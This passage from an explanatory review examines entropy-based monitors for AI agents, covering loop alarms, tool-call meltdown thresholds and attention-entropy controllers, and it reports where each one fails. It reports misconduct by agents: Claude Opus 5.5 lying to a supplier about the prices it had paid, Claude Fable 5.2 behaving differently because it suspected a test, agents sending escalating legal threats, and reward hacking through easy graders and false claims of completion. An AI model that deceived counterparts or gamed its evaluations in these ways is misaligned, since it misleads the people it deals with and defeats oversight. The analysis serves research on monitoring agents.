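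*TIDE* also measured action entropy, found it lower on looping steps than on other steps, and concluded that most loops come from overconfidence. But the low entropy was measured during the loops, so it could equally reflect confidence that the agent gained by repeating itself. Only the terminal-agent work tracks entropy before the loop begins.

Even there, as with text loops, the lead time depends on where the loop is said to start. Suppose an agent spends 80 turns trying small variations on one failed command, then settles into repeating a single version of it, and entropy falls when the variations begin. If the loop starts at the first identical command, the fall in entropy comes 80 turns before it. If the variations count as equivalent actions, the agent was already looping, and an entropy alarm would be detecting the loop rather than predicting it. The alarm would be useful either way,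 because a check for exact repeats would miss those 80 turns.

Entropy also falls when an agent is making progress. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between reductions in entropy and high-quality tool calls, and they use these reductions as a training signal. An agent that has just found a bug, for example, has less to be uncertain about. An alarm based on entropy therefore has to distinguish an agent that is getting stuck from one that is close to the answer, even though entropy may fall in the same way in both cases.

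### Comparing recent actions with a healthy baseline

Duan, Shieh and colleagues turn the fall into an online warning by comparing action entropies from a recent window with a baseline from non-looping behaviour. They use the Mann–Whitney U test, a test of whether the values in one group tend to be lower than those in another. It uses only the order of the values, so they need not follow a bell curve. This suits entropy, because most readings are near zero and a few are very high.

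Here is a small invented example. The four most recent actions have entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 bits, and five baseline actions have 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 bits. The test sorts all nine together:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Group | recent | recent | recent | baseline | baseline | recent | baseline | baseline | baseline |

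The recent actions hold ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. Four values can't have a rank sum below $1+2+3+4 = 10$, and $U$ is the excess over that minimum:

$$U = 12 - 10 = 2 .$$

$U$ also counts the pairs in which a recent reading is higher than a baseline reading. Here $U$ is 2, because the recent reading of 0.8 is higher than the baseline readings of 0.6 and 0.7. With 20 possible pairs, we would expect $U$ to be about 10 if the agent were behaving normally. Dividing $U$ by 20 gives 0.1, the chance that a randomly chosen recent reading is higher than a randomly chosen baseline reading. This is the same calculation as AUROC, applied to the recent and baseline readings.

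The four recent values could occupy the nine ranks in 126 ways, all equally likely if the two groups don't differ. Only four of these give a $U$ of 2 or less, so chance would produce a result this low about 3.2% of the time. Changing the highest baseline value from 1.4 to 14 bits would not change $U$, because the value's rank would stay the same.

That 3.2% would greatly understate the false positive rate of an alarm, because a healthy run with 50 separate windows would cross the threshold at least once about 80% of the time. The calculation also assumes independent readings, but neighbouring actions in a run tend to be alike. An agent working through ten similar files will produce ten similar entropies, and the test would treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

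If healthy agents also become more certain as they near the end of a task, a baseline taken from early turns would make their late progress look like an approaching loop. Comparing an agent's entropy at turn 150 with that of healthy runs at the same turn would avoid this, if enough healthy runs last that long.

### Raising the temperature or summarising the history

Duan, Shieh and colleagues then tested two interventions based on the signal. Adaptive temperature makes the agent's choice of actions more varied. Summarisation leaves the sampling alone and replaces the agent's accumulated history with a shorter account of it. Both reduced the share of runs that looped:

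| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature prevented more loops than summarisation on both models. It removed 40% of loops for Qwen3-Coder but only 14% for Klear, compared with 30% and 8% for summarisation. Most loops therefore still occurred with either treatment, either because the warning missed them or because the intervention didn't work, and the overall rates don't show which.

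The ranking changes when task success is considered. Duan, Shieh and colleagues judge summarisation to be more stable and say it better preserves accuracy for strong models. That is plausible, since a higher temperature makes every choice more random, including the ones the agent was getting right, so the agent can escape a loop by typing a worse command and gain little.

Raising the temperature should work better early, before repetition becomes nearly certain. In a simplified model, the agent's next action is a single choice between repeating and doing something else. If the probability of repeating is 0.9, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of doing something else from 10% to 19%. If the probability of repeating is 0.99, the same change increases that chance from 1% to only 4.5%.

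Both treatments look less promising in other experiments. *DeLoop* tested a fixed temperature of 0.7 in place of greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B with a summarised history. The loop rate went from 57.3% to 63.3%. This was one run of 300 tasks, so the increase may be noise, but there was no sign of a decrease. Task success rose from 25.1% to 29.3%. More varied actions seem to have helped the agent solve problems without stopping it from repeating calls.

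Summarisation also has a mixed record. It nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate on CodeGym, and a version that kept an explicit ledger of past actions raised the rate further, to 62.7%. *TIDE* gave four small models summaries of their history in five environments and scored how quickly they solved tasks. The summaries lowered the score in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

The timing may explain part of the disagreement. *DeLoop* summarises whenever the history gets too long, even when the agent is making good progress and needs the details. An intervention based on a loop warning would mostly replace histories that had already become repetitive, so less useful detail would be lost.

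### What makes an agent repeat an action

If falling entropy causes loops, raising it should prevent them, and the modest success of adaptive temperature fits that idea. But a repetitive history could also cause both the fall in entropy and the loops, by making the agent more confident and more likely to repeat itself.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) provides evidence that agents copy their own past turns. Each token in a new turn attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier turns. Attention to those earlier turns grew as the history got longer, while attention to the environment's responses stayed fairly level. A language model treats examples in its context as a pattern to continue, and an agent's history is a long list of examples of its own behaviour.

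Cutting the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9. The harness dropped everything except the latest round each time the history reached 12 rounds. Summarising the dropped rounds gave almost the same score, 68.8. Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries help more by removing old turns than through what they contain. The same could be true of the summarisation in the terminal-agent experiments. The scores measure success rather than looping, so they are only indirect evidence about loops.

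*DeLoop* found that removing history had almost the opposite effect. At 300 points in CodeGym runs, it deleted the record of the agent's most recent call from the context. The chance that Qwen3-8B would immediately make the same call again rose from 3.3% to 48.8%. Here the agent repeats itself because the context no longer shows that it has already acted.

These findings are compatible if an agent's history both discourages repeats, by recording what the agent has already tried, and encourages them, by supplying a pattern to copy. Cutting the history removes both effects, and the net effect on repetition will depend on the task. An agent playing a game loses little when old turns disappear if each new observation shows the whole state of the game, but an agent searching a large codebase may have no other way of knowing where it has looked.

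Falling entropy would be a sign that an agent is copying an earlier call, but not that it is repeating a call whose record it has lost. Without that record, its context is much the same as it was the first time, so its output entropy should be about the same too. Loops of this second kind are common. With a summarised history, 32.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated only calls that the summary had replaced, and another 25.2% repeated a call that was still visible in the context.

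Another *DeLoop* result suggests that agents don't need to be very confident to loop. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the paper compared the probability of the repeated action with that of the action that later broke the loop. The loop-breaking action was more probable at 49.6% of these points. If the model had been strongly inclined to repeat itself, the repeated action would have been more probable at nearly all of them. However, this comparison doesn't measure entropy, and many of these loops were probably short.

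The evidence therefore supports the idea that a repetitive history is one cause of both low entropy and looping, but it does not rule out some effect of low entropy itself. A better experiment would put an agent in the same situation after two histories of equal length, one varied and one repetitive, and compare action entropy and the rate of repetition. It would then keep the varied history and lower the temperature to test whether low entropy is enough to start a loop. Wan and colleagues ran a similar comparison of actions after long and short histories in identical situations, but they measured copying through attention.

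A monitor can use a fall in entropy as a warning even if the fall is only a symptom of looping. The choice of remedy depends more on the cause, because raising the temperature leaves a repetitive history in place, and that history can lead the agent back into the loop once the temperature returns to normal.

### A gradual fall or a sudden one

In text loops, token entropy drops sharply once the repetition starts, whereas action entropy seems to fall for many turns before an agent's actions begin to loop. Measuring both declines in tokens makes this difference harder to explain, because a turn can contain hundreds of tokens. A fall over tens of turns may therefore span tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the drop in a text loop.

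New tool results may account for some of the difference. In a text loop, repeated text soon fills the recent context. An agent's repeated actions are separated by tool results, which often differ, so its context would become repetitive more slowly and its confidence could grow more slowly too.

The gradual fall might also come from averaging. Suppose the entropy of ten agents drops suddenly from 1 bit to almost zero, the first of them 100 turns before its loop, the next 90 turns before, and so on down to 10. Their average would fall in a nearly straight line. An alarm monitors one agent at a time, so it would register a sudden drop 10 to 100 turns before the loop.

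## Tool-call entropy as a sign of incoherent behaviour

Agents can also fail by drifting, taking steps that have less and less to do with the task. Some of the clearest cases come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for the machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock by e-mail, set prices and direct a sub-agent that refilled the machine. None of this is hard, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens.

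### Drift in a simulated business

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth of any model, at $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, it told the sub-agent to restock before a delivery had arrived and treated the resulting errors as a system failure. It searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It then answered automatic reminders to continue by insisting that the business was dead.

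Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake. It checked its inventory once, before an order arrived, and then e-mailed the supplier every day to demand its money back. The deadlines in its legal threats shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness executed none of them for about 1,300 messages.

The agents could have recovered by waiting or by checking the inventory again later. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the average day an agent's context filled up and the average day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, on average, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context was full.

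The best newer models stay coherent for much longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder edition of the benchmark from Backlund and Petersson's company, agents run the business for a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. They deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The top models keep using tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026, with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, but an agent can earn much less than that and still be coherent.

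Recent problems on the benchmark look quite different from the FBI e-mails. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th, suspected it was in a test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent can lie about prices or order too little while its tool calls remain orderly.

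### An alarm that counts tools

Khanal and colleagues proposed an automatic test for the moment an agent loses coherence, which they call the meltdown onset point. It uses tool-call entropy, so it needs only the names of the tools an agent called. If $H(t)$ is the entropy of the five most recent calls at step $t$, the meltdown onset point is the first step at which

$$H(t) > 1.711 \text{ bits} \quad\text{and}\quad H(t) - H(t-5) > 0 .$$

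The first condition requires varied tool use, and the second requires it to be more varied than it was five steps earlier. The second condition is included because a healthy agent may explore with many tools for a long time, while a meltdown should make tool use suddenly more varied.

Five calls can produce very few entropy values. A tool used once contributes 0.464 bits, and a tool used twice contributes 0.529. If an agent uses one tool twice and three others once each, the entropy is $0.529 + 3 \times 0.464 = 1.92$ bits. The table lists every possible split.

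| Calls per tool | Different tools | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent therefore crosses the 1.711-bit threshold exactly when its last five calls include at least four different tools. A threshold of 1.6 or 1.9 would give the same alarm. The printed formula could also be read as covering six calls, but the rule would still require at least four tools, because three tools produce at most about 1.58 bits over any number of calls, and four tools in six calls produce at least 1.79.

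This rule misses the loops that Khanal and colleagues count as meltdowns, because five calls to one tool score zero bits and five calls that alternate between two tools score 0.97. It even misses their example of disorganised behaviour, an agent that calls read, write, read, search, read and write with no strategy. The first five of those calls score 1.37 bits and the last five score 1.52.

The second condition is easier to meet than it seems, because the required rise is zero and any increase is enough. An agent that goes from three tools to four therefore meets both conditions. But an agent that uses four tools in every window from the start stays at 1.92 bits and never triggers the alarm. The alarm also can't trigger before the tenth call, because until then there aren't two full windows to compare.

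### The alarm and the vending machine

The rule would probably rank the worst Vending-Bench runs above the best. If Haiku sent one e-mail and then moved to the next day throughout its daily threats, its tool-call entropy would stay at 0.97 bits while the e-mails became increasingly deranged. Once o3-mini stopped making valid calls, there would be no new calls to measure, so the entropy would stay at its last value for the remaining 1,300 messages.

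In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent checked its balance, wrote notes and moved to the next day, every day. Five consecutive calls from that cycle score 1.52 bits. When stock ran low, the agent also told the sub-agent to refill the machine and then asked the sub-agent what it had done. A restocking day could therefore consist of five calls to five different tools, which scores 2.32 bits and triggers the alarm. The alarm would thus flag normal restocking but fail to detect the agent's threats to its supplier.

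Backlund and Petersson did notice that agents made fewer tool calls as runs went on. In its longest run, o3-mini spent whole periods waiting for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Counting calls per simulated day would have picked this up. This fits with the second edition, where the top models used tools at a steady rate. However, an agent whose business needs little attention would also make few calls.

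### A test on 23,392 runs

Khanal and colleagues applied the rule in a study of how reliable agents are on longer tasks. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them into four groups by length, from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times under each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 of the 23,760 planned runs. The agents had six tools for reading files, writing files, listing directories, running commands, searching the web and fetching pages, and a seventh for ending the run.

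The alarm rates below come from the simpler of the two harnesses. The other added a notepad where the agent could store observations, but the notepad didn't improve any model's results on the longer tasks.

| Model | Success on very long tasks | Alarm: short | Alarm: medium | Alarm: long | Alarm: very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.8% | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
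| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 66.7% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| The other six | 8.1–55.6% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

The alarm sounded most often for two of the best models and almost never for the worst. Llama 3.1 8B failed 92% of the very long tasks without triggering it once. Across all ten models, 48% of very long runs failed, but the alarm sounded on only 3.6%. Even if all of those runs had failed, the rule would have caught less than 8% of the failures. Many of the other failures were presumably ordinary errors, which a meltdown detector shouldn't be expected to catch.

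It is not known whether the alarms came from failing runs. Khanal and colleagues planned to label meltdowns by hand and choose the thresholds that best matched the labels, but they postponed this and set the thresholds automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks. Their "meltdown rate" is therefore the share of runs in which an agent's tool use met the two conditions, and nobody has checked how many of those runs contained a meltdown.

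The published rates show that some runs with an alarm succeeded. On medium tasks, DeepSeek V3 triggered the alarm in about 10% of its runs but failed only about 7%. Even if every failed run triggered the alarm, roughly three in ten of the runs with an alarm must have succeeded. On the very long tasks, the alarm rate of 19% is slightly below the failure rate of 20%, so anywhere from none to all of the runs with an alarm could have failed.

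### Ambitious strategies or varied tools

Khanal and colleagues call the pattern a paradox. In their account, strong models attempt ambitious strategies on long tasks, which usually work but sometimes degenerate into incoherent behaviour, while weak models follow shallow routines that never raise entropy but also fail to finish the task.

Part of this explanation conflicts with how entropy is calculated. One of the spirals it describes is an agent calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments, but that lowers tool-call entropy towards zero. Exploring one dead end after another could raise it if each attempt uses different tools.

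A simpler explanation is that capable agents use more kinds of tools because the work requires it. For example, an agent fixing a slow database query might list the directory, read the code, write a fix, run the tests and read the output file. Those five calls use four tools and have an entropy of 1.92 bits. If the agent had spent the previous five calls mostly reading, the alarm would go off at about the time it solved the problem. A weaker agent that kept reading files until it gave up would never trigger the alarm.

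The rates for medium and long tasks fit this explanation better than one based on failure. From medium to long tasks, the alarm rate fell by about half for both DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, while the failure rate rose from 7% to 15% for DeepSeek V3 and from 6% to 18% for MiniMax M2.5. If most alarms came from strategies that had gone wrong, the alarm rate should have risen too.

Neither ability nor the demands of the work can fully explain how often the alarm is triggered, because Kimi K2.5 matched DeepSeek V3's success rate on the very long tasks but triggered the alarm about a fifth as often. The difference might come from which tools each model tends to choose. An agent can list, read and write files with the dedicated tools, or do all three by running shell commands, and the rule would count three tools in the first case and one in the second.

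Longer runs also have more chances to trigger the alarm. With a limit of 70 steps, a run that uses all of them has about 60 chances, and one that stops before the tenth call has none. On very long tasks, a quarter of GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it had completed the first part of the task, compared with 11% for DeepSeek V3. Some of those runs may have been too short to trigger the alarm.

To separate these explanations, someone would need to compare runs by the same model on the same task, with and without an alarm. If spiralling ambition is the cause, the runs with an alarm should fail more often. Khanal and colleagues have released the logs of every run, so the comparison would need no new experiments.

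### Loops already removed, and a remedy not yet tried

The low alarm rates also don't show that the agents rarely looped. The harness separately stopped any run in which the agent repeated the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times within six steps. It also stopped runs that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit meant to catch stuck agents. The study's most obvious meltdowns may therefore have been cut off and not counted as meltdowns. Loops with small changes to the arguments could continue, but the entropy alarm would miss most of those.

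Khanal and colleagues recommend responding to an alarm by resetting the agent's context. The harness would save the last verified state, open a fresh context and continue from there. This is more sensible than abandoning the run, since the models that trigger the alarm usually succeed. But they haven't tested it, and they expect it to recover "substantial value" for the strongest models, which assumes that runs with an alarm are going wrong. A reset would also interrupt runs that were going well, as DeepSeek V3's must have been on medium tasks, and make the agent rediscover anything that the saved state left out. The mixed results from summarising agents' histories suggest that this disruption could be significant.

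They also proposed looking for a rise in entropy a few steps before the onset, so that a harness could stop a run early. The results include the median step at which the alarm triggered (17 for DeepSeek V3 on very long tasks and 24 for MiniMax M2.5), but not the lead time before any failure.

### Why a second threshold doesn't solve the problem

Adding a lower threshold to the alarm would not fix the problem, because healthy agents don't stay between the two thresholds. Low tool-call entropy might indicate a loop, and high entropy might indicate scattered behaviour, but a healthy agent reading one document after another scores zero, while a competent bug fix can score 1.92 and a well-run restocking day 2.32.

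An agent can have high tool-call entropy without exploring. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) measured an agent that writes study plans. In all six runs, it used four planning tools once each, in the same order, and then wrote a successful plan. Its tool-call entropy was 2 bits, which is above the meltdown threshold, though the runs were too short to meet the condition about a rise in entropy. Six runs of a scripted task are thin evidence about agents in general, but they show that a fixed procedure can produce high entropy.

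The number of tools also limits what a threshold can detect. An agent that picked at random among six tools would use at least four of them in 56% of five-call windows, so the rule would catch random behaviour quickly. With four tools the figure is 23%, and with three it is zero. An agent that works entirely through a command line has one tool, so its tool-call entropy is always zero, whether it is working well, looping or issuing meaningless commands.

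Arigbabu treats entropy as a description of behaviour that may justify a closer look, and suggests comparing it with what is normal for the same kind of task. A sudden increase would be worth checking in an agent that has always answered similar requests with one search tool. Comparing runs at the same stage of a task should also help. Agents often explore widely at first and narrow down as evidence comes in, so a jump in variety near the end may be more suspicious than one at the start. That assumption would still need testing, because the end of a coding task often involves editing, running tests and checking files in quick succession.

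Some of the ambiguity arises because the calculation leaves out the calls' arguments, results and order. A methodical cycle of reading, writing and testing therefore scores the same as those calls in random order. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a monitor called ToolPulse that uses this information. To find cycles, it labels each call by its role in fixing a bug and searches the sequence of labels for repeated patterns. To find an agent stuck on one approach, it compares recent steps by their tool names and arguments, the length of the reasoning and the result, the running time and whether there was an error.

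Entropy would still be ambiguous if it were computed from the model's probabilities instead of tool counts. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computed action entropy over 17 possible actions and noted that it describes how concentrated the probabilities are, but not which action is most likely. An agent that is nearly certain to check its work can have the same entropy as one that is nearly certain to skip the check.

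## Token entropy in successful and failed agent runs

Token probabilities hold more information than a list of tool names, but failing runs have higher token entropy than successful ones in some studies and lower in others. In one case, both patterns appeared with the same model on the same questions.

### The normal rise after a tool call

Token entropy varies a lot within a healthy run. Dong and colleagues measured it in two agents, one answering knowledge questions with a search engine and one solving computational problems with a Python interpreter. Entropy tended to increase during the early reasoning, but it was higher still in the 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. Search results raised it more than Python output did. They think entropy rises after a tool result because the result is unlike the text the model has been writing, and rises more after search results because they leave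 more to interpret than a number does.

An absolute threshold would therefore produce false alarms. Suppose a search agent averages 0.3 bits in ordinary reasoning and 1.2 bits just after each search. An alarm set at 0.8 bits would go off after each of the 20 searches in a healthy run. Raising the threshold to 1.5 bits would prevent these false alarms, but the alarm would miss an agent whose entropy in ordinary reasoning had tripled to 0.9 bits.

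Dong and colleagues use a relative measure in training, not monitoring. Their software records the entropy of a run's first few tokens and compares it with the entropy after each tool result. If the rise is large enough, the software samples several continuations from that point. High entropy is therefore treated as a sign of a good place to explore. Used as an alarm, this comparison would still go off on healthy steps, because entropy after a tool result is normally above its starting level. It would be fairer to compare the entropy of the 20th token after a search with that of the 20th token after searches in successful runs.

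The relationship between entropy and failure also depends on the type of text. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) traced token entropy through the steps of 500 coding runs, half of them successful. In each step, the agent first reasons and then writes an action. Entropy differed between successful and failing actions in both the reasoning and the action text, but in opposite directions. A monitor that averages over the whole step could therefore miss the difference entirely. For example, if failure shifted entropy by 0.2 bits one way in the reasoning and 0.2 bits the other way in an action of equal length, the average wouldn't change.

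### Long wrong runs with low entropy

Zhou and colleagues compared right and wrong runs across harnesses, pairing three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Kimi-K2.6) with three open-source harnesses (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode). They also ran each model directly, with a single response and no tools. Their main entropy analysis covers Qwen and Gemma on AIME 26, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and HLE-Verifiable (expert questions from many fields). A further analysis covers Gemma on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. All entropies are top-$K$ estimates, which underestimate the true entropy when a model is uncertain.

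Entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong. This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues plot entropy against the number of tokens since the tool result. Both findings would fit if entropy jumps when a result arrives and then declines as the model works through it. The decline also makes sense in wrong runs, since an agent that read an outdated page may be as sure of its next step as one that read a correct page.

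With direct prompting and with OpenCode, Zhou and colleagues found long wrong runs with low average entropy. On MMMU-Pro, the relationship between entropy and failure depended on the harness:

| Harness (Gemma on MMMU-Pro) | Average entropy of wrong runs |
|---|---|
| None (direct prompting) | Low in a long tail of lengthy runs |
| OpenCode | Low in a long tail of lengthy runs |
| OpenClaw | Largely overlaps with that of right runs |
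| ZeroClaw | Higher than that of right runs |

A low-entropy alarm tuned on OpenCode would therefore tend to flag correct runs under ZeroClaw, even with the same model and questions. The relationship between entropy and correctness also reversed within OpenCode. Wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones when they made about four tool calls, but lower entropy when they made six or more. Zhou and colleagues plot these results but do not report an AUROC, so it is unclear how well any threshold would work, even within one harness.

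Averaging over a whole run may explain part of the pattern. Suppose a model reasons for 2,000 tokens at 0.5 bits, then repeats itself for 18,000 tokens at 0.02 bits. Its average is 0.07 bits, from which we can tell almost nothing about the part where it went wrong. A short run that ends in a hesitant wrong guess might average 0.7 bits. Both runs failed, but one average is below that of a healthy run at 0.5 bits and the other is above it.

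If failed runs differ from successful ones mainly in length, a token counter could detect them without token probabilities. When Qwen answered GPQA-Diamond questions, its wrong runs used 2.2 times as many output tokens as its right ones with direct prompting and 3.3 times as many with OpenCode, but only 1.1 times as many with ZeroClaw. This is consistent with low-entropy tails appearing with direct prompting and OpenCode but not with ZeroClaw. The OpenClaw results don't fit this pattern, because wrong runs were 11.9 times as long as right ones but the entropies on MMMU-Pro overlapped. The comparison is also loose because the length and entropy results come from different models and benchmarks.

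Repetition is an obvious candidate for what fills the long runs. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol label the errors in 2,857 wrong attempts. It marked an attempt as repetitive if the agent went through substantially the same reasoning, query or action at least twice without new evidence or progress. On HLE-Verifiable, the rates for OpenCode and ZeroClaw look similar overall but differ within each model:

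| Model | OpenCode | ZeroClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19.0% (15 of 79) | 33.3% (31 of 93) |
| Kimi | 16.2% (12 of 74) | 24.4% (19 of 78) |
| Qwen | 66.0% (66 of 100) | 76.6% (36 of 47) |
| All three | 36.8% (93 of 253) | 39.4% (86 of 218) |

OpenCode's rate is 8 to 14 percentage points lower than ZeroClaw's for every model. The overall gap is under 3 points because Qwen, which repeats itself most, makes up 40% of OpenCode's sample and 22% of ZeroClaw's.

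These labels can't confirm that repetition caused the low entropy. Zhou and colleagues didn't report entropy separately for repetitive and non-repetitive attempts, and they labelled only wrong attempts, so the labels don show how often correct attempts were repetitive. The labels also don't measure how long the repetition lasted. Duration matters because a brief repetition would hardly change a run's average entropy, but one that lasted until the budget ran out would largely determine it. Of the same wrong attempts, 13.0% under OpenCode ran out of budget and none did under ZeroClaw.

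The labels are fairly noisy. In a separate check covering all 17 error types, GPT-5.6-sol agreed with two human annotators on 88.0% of decisions, about as often as they agreed with each other (86.8%). Most decisions were "no", which makes high agreement easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54 between the model and the humans and 0.47 between the humans.

### Errors that come with high entropy

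Other studies found higher entropy in wrong answers. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) studied looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one. "Looped" refers to this design, not to repetitive output. The paper averaged token entropy over each response and called the result trace entropy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, wrong responses generally had higher trace entropy than right ones.

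Much of the uncertainty came from "hard" tokens, on which the model's confidence rose during its early passes and then fell. These made up about 10–15% of the text. When Yu and colleagues replaced hard tokens in correct GSM8K responses, 52.9% of the responses became wrong, compared with 31.3% when they replaced other tokens. The experiment shows that hard tokens matter to the answer, but not that uncertainty about them causes ordinary errors, because replacing an important token does damage however confident the model was.

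These results may not carry over to agents. The main model, Huginn-0125, is small and solved only about a third of GSM8K problems. It wrote short solutions without tools, which left little room for the long, confident wrong runs that Zhou and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues show the difference in histograms but give no AUROC. Trace entropy is an average over the finished response, so a monitor would have to use a partial average to give a warning before the response ends.

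High entropy can also show where a failing agent went wrong. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) examined fragments of failed terminal tasks from Qwen3.5-4B, with labels on the passages that caused the failure. Of the labelled passages, 72% had entropy above the 80th percentile for their run, and 46% were above the 90th. Among random passages of the same length, 20% were above the 80th percentile.

That is a strong result for finding an error in a run that has already failed, but a much weaker one for raising an alarm during a run. Every run has a top fifth of passages, including the successful ones, and the exact percentile is known only once the run is over. Most alarms would be false even in a failed run. If 2% of passages caused the failure, flagging the top fifth would catch 72% of those passages, but only about 7% of the flagged passages would be causes.

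The two sets of findings could both be right if very high and very low entropy are both bad. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reaches this conclusion for groups of cooperating agents, associating success with moderate, stable entropy. It describes very high entropy as erratic reasoning and near-zero entropy as a sign that the agents settled too early. However, its token-level case studies show only the first question from each dataset. The paper also reports that the best level depends on task difficulty, so an alarm with upper and lower thresholds would need different ones for different tasks, and probably for different harnesses too.

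Uncertainty may also become informative too late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents on long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. It cites earlier work in which the model's confidence in its final step was sometimes a better guide than its average confidence over the whole run. Checking confidence at the final step could stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but the agent would already have used most of its budget.

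### Attention entropy before a reasoning collapse

The most specific claim of advance warning concerns attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Token entropy, by contrast, measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. One can change without the other. For example, a model can spread its attention over a whole page of text and still assign nearly all its probability to one next token.

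Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, averaged attention entropy over all of a model's layers and attention heads while it solved difficult maths problems. They report that it rose sharply 2 to 4 tokens before the reasoning collapsed, with an average lead time of 3.2 tokens. Their controller, Halo, works as follows:

1. For each token, it converts the attention entropy $\bar{H}$ into a drift score, $0.85\,\bar{H} - 2.5$, which is positive when $\bar{H}$ is above about 2.94.
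2. It adds the scores up as the model writes.
3. When the total reaches 5, it has the model summarise its verified progress, discards the rest of the reasoning and restarts from the summary.

Three tokens of warning would be enough for software to pause the model before it finished a command, but far too few for a person to step in. The lead time also seems to be measured from the rise in entropy, not from the controller's alarm. At an attention entropy of 3.5, each token adds 0.475 to the total, so a total that starts from zero needs 11 tokens to reach the threshold of 5. The collapse would have happened by then, unless the total was already close to the threshold.

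To set the two constants in the drift score, Li, Wu and colleagues marked by hand the first wrong step in 100 examples, then compared the tokens before it with the tokens after it. Later tokens can attend to more text, so the maximum possible attention entropy rises from about 10 bits over 1,000 tokens to about 12 bits over 4,000. Some increase in entropy after the wrong step could therefore come from length alone, and only a comparison with healthy responses at the same position could rule this out.

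They also report a correlation of 0.88 between the running total and how far the reasoning had drifted. They measured drift as the distance between the model's hidden states and GPT-4o's hidden states, which OpenAI does not make public. Even if they were available, the distance would be hard to interpret because hidden states from different models have no shared coordinates. Two quantities that both tend to grow over a long response would also correlate strongly whether or not one predicts the other.

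Halo improved accuracy in the reported tests, but the paper reports two success rates, 56.8% and 49.7%, for what appears to be the same model, benchmark and settings. Restarting from a clean summary might help regardless of what triggers it. Comparing Halo with a controller that restarts equally often, but at random moments, would show how much the entropy signal contributes. The paper gives no false positive rate, though it acknowledges that a more sensitive setting might react to tokens that naturally have high entropy, such as complex mathematical symbols.

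### Predicting an agent's next bad action

Entropy may be more useful when combined with other signals. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested this on reward hacking, where a model scores well on some measure without doing the intended task. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based game that offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned five versions of each model on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples.

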